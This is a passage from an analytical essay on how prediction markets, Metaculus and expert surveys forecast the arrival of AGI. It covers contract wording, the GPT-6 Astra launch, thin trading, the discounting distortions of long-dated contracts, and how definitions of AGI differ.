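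Another Kalshi contract depends on whether OpenAI itself announces that it has achieved AGI. In April 2026 it implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. On Polymarket, the chance of an announcement before 2027 was 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Polymarket settles the contract through a system called UMA, in which an approved proposer submits an outcome that stands unless someone challenges it. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's cryptocurrency.

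The prices for "any company" and "OpenAI" before 2030 differ by 27 points. They were recorded two months apart, so news in between may explain some of the gap. The rest presumably reflects the other companies that might make the claim, including ones with weaker systems and more to gain from publicity.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much the wording matters. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials.

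The statement "we are now in the AGI era" probably doesn't satisfy Kalshi's broad contract, because it doesn't explicitly say that OpenAI has achieved AGI. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026) covers Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived. That shouldn't count either, since Huang runs Nvidia and was talking about another company's model.

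Polymarket's wording leaves more room for argument. Its contract for 2025, preserved in Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*, would have paid if OpenAI "or an official representative" announced that it had created AGI. Brockman, as company president, is arguably an official representative. Polymarket could also use a consensus of credible reporting to settle the contract. Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, put Brockman's closing line in the headline. ClearMarket notes that the 2026 contract also relies on several sources and has no rule for when they disagree.

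The chance of an announcement can also change while the technology stays the same. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft gave the term AGI legal consequences, and Brockman pointed out at the briefing that it no longer does. OpenAI therefore has less to lose from an announcement, so a trader should raise the probability, but that increase would mislead a reader who treats the price as a measure of AI progress.

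Announcement contracts have one advantage over bets on transformative AI. Money will still be useful the day after an announcement, so traders needn't worry that their winnings will arrive too late to matter.

### How much money is behind the prices?

AGI markets attract much less money than markets on more immediate questions. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 had attracted about $78,000 by June 2026. The 2025 version reached $358,000 from about 1,000 traders, averaging roughly $68 a transaction. Astral Codex Ten mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week, and The Information reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a week.

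One person with a few thousand dollars could probably move such a small market, at least for a while, so the kind of manipulation that Sarma and colleagues warn about is fairly cheap. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but they would have to notice the change and think it worth their time.

Kalshi's prices also imply an odd drop in the chance of a first AGI announcement between 2029 and 2030. They give a 36% chance that no company will announce AGI before 2029, and a 7% chance that the first announcement will come during that year. If nobody has announced it by the start of 2029, the chance of an announcement that year is therefore 7/36, or 19%. The same calculation for 2030 gives 2/29, or 7%, because the prices imply a 29% chance of no announcement before 2030 and only a 2% chance that the first will come during that year. Thin trading and the cost of tying up money for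 years seem the more likely explanations, though traders may think companies will lose interest in the term.

Employees may have information that market prices don't reflect. The Information describes companies scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information, and Kalshi bars anyone who holds such information from trading the broad AGI contract. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want accurate prices. For a contract on an announcement, though, the most valuable inside information might be a draft press release. Trading on it would make the price a better forecast of the announcement but not better evidence about AGI.

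### A 60% chance for 42 cents

Even an honest, busy market would have trouble with distant dates, because traders have to pay now and wait. If a contract pays $1 after *t* years with probability *p*, and a trader could safely earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere, the contract is worth

*p*/(1 + *r*)^*t*.

If a contract has a 60% chance of paying $1 in nine years and investors require a 4% annual return, its price is 0.60/1.04^9, or 42 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by 18 percentage points.

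The delay also discourages people from betting against the event. A trader who agrees that the chance is 60% would pay only 28 cents for a contract that pays if the event doesn't happen (0.40/1.04^9). Together, the two buyers would offer 70 cents, but the platform needs a dollar to pay the winner. They will trade only if they disagree by at least 42 percentage points, for instance if one thinks the chance is 80% and the other 35%.

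The price of a contract on a distant event can therefore be too high as well as too low. If every trader thought the event had a 5% chance, the price could still stay at 30 cents for a long time. Betting against the event would cost 70 cents and pay $1 nine years later with 95% probability, which is worth only 67 cents today. Traders would expect to earn more from a savings account than from a bet that corrected the price.

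Interest on the money in a trader's account reduces the problem if the platform also pays it on open bets. If the platform pays a rate *i* on the value of the bet, the contract is worth

*p* × ((1 + *i*)/(1 + *r*))^*t*.

The 60% chance is worth 55 cents at 3% interest and the full 60 cents at 4%, where the distortion disappears. Interest paid only on idle cash increases the distortion, because a trader has to give up that interest to place a bet.

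The effect is smaller over shorter periods but still matters. The contract on an announcement before 2031 was priced at 73 cents with about four and a half years left. If open bets earned no interest, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would bet against an announcement only if they thought its chance was below 68%. They would buy only if they thought the chance was above 87% if the contract paid at the end, or above 79% if they expected an announcement within about two years, since the contract could then pay early. Anyone with a view in between would stay out. The price is therefore good evidence that some traders find an announcement likely, but a poor guide to the average view.

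### Metaculus

Metaculus avoids most of these problems because its users forecast without betting money, so their wealth doesn't affect how much their forecasts count. The site combines their forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. But these users chose to answer a question about AGI, so they probably pay more attention to AI than most people do.

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system has four conditions, and a single system must meet all of them:

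- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose it exchange text, images and audio with it and with people.
- It has the robotic ability to put together a complicated model car from its instructions.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and averages at least 90%.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try.

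Two of the four conditions are benchmarks, so the forecast can't independently confirm what benchmarks show. When a model scores higher on MMLU, the forecast date should move partly because an MMLU score is one of the conditions.

The benchmarks may also be the easier conditions to meet. The first general AI system can't arrive until the slowest condition is met. The best models have averaged around 90% on MMLU since 2024, and higher scores won't make the robot arrive sooner. Suppose a forecaster expects software to meet its three conditions in 2027 and a robot to build the car in 2032. If new results persuade them that the software will be ready a year sooner, their forecast is still 2032.

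This may be one reason why the forecast doesn't follow benchmark scores closely. In the sample of 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi compared with bond yields, the median date moved later around the time of 13 of them, although most new models were better than the ones they replaced. Forecasters also react to how good a model is compared with what they expected, so a record score can move the date later if they had expected a higher one.

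Over a longer period, the forecasts have clearly shortened. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on Metaculus's weaker and stronger definitions of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even when the definition includes robotics. Their figures are rounded, so they don't show differences of several years between the two questions.

### Asking experts

Surveys give every respondent equal weight, but their results depend on who is asked and who replies. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in 2023. Their median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey. Most researchers probably had no firm view of the 22nd century, since a single year of progress is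 unlikely to justify a change of 48 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. It also gives them a much more detailed definition. The table compares these surveys with the platforms. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money.

| Question | Who answered | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will any company announce AGI? | Kalshi traders | June 2026 | 71% before 2030 |
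| Will OpenAI announce AGI? | Kalshi traders | April 2026 | 44% before 2030 |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI? | Polymarket traders | June 2026 | 12% before 2027 |
| When will AGI arrive? | Manifold users | Undated | Even chance by 2036 |
| When will a system meet Metaculus's conditions? | Metaculus users | 2025 | In about five years |
| When will machines outperform people at every task? | Published AI researchers | 2023 | Median 2047 |
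| When will all labour be fully automated? | Published AI researchers | 2023 | Median 2116 |
| When will AI beat strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work? | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

None of these groups is a sample of the general public. Kalshi's traders probably come closest, since they need no expertise, but they are people who like to bet and have the money to do it.

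### How much do definitions explain?

Definitions and wording account for the largest gap in the table, between the two medians from the AI Impacts survey. Sarma and colleagues found that even with a fixed definition, the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is as large as the difference between Manifold's estimate of 2036 and the researchers' estimate of 2047.

The Kalshi price and the expert surveys are about different events, so they could both be right if a company announces AGI long before any system meets the Institute's definition. If they were about the same event, they would be incompatible, because a median of 2050 leaves at most a 50% chance of AGI before then, while the Kalshi price implies a 71% chance before 2030. OpenAI's charter also sets a high bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable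 work". An announcement today would be premature by that standard. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows.

The gap between Metaculus and the Institute's experts is harder to explain by definition alone. Metaculus requires a robot, while the Institute excludes physical work, which should make Metaculus's date later. But the rest of Metaculus's question is much easier. A system could pass a Turing test, two old benchmarks and a model-building exercise without being able to replace a good tax lawyer, which the Institute's AGI must do at a competitive price. Nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

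Sarma and colleagues note that even people who share a background, an employer and the same evidence can disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Forecasts also depend on when a survey is taken. The AI Impacts respondents answered in 2023, before reasoning models appeared, and the change in the median since the previous year's survey suggests that a new survey could give a quite different date.

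A representative opinion poll would count everyone equally, including people who have never thought about AGI. That makes it a poor way to estimate when AGI will arrive, but it could help to explain bond prices. The argument that expected growth raises interest rates depends on people saving less because they expect to be rich. A poll that asked about both AI and savings could show how many people do this and how much of the country's wealth they own.
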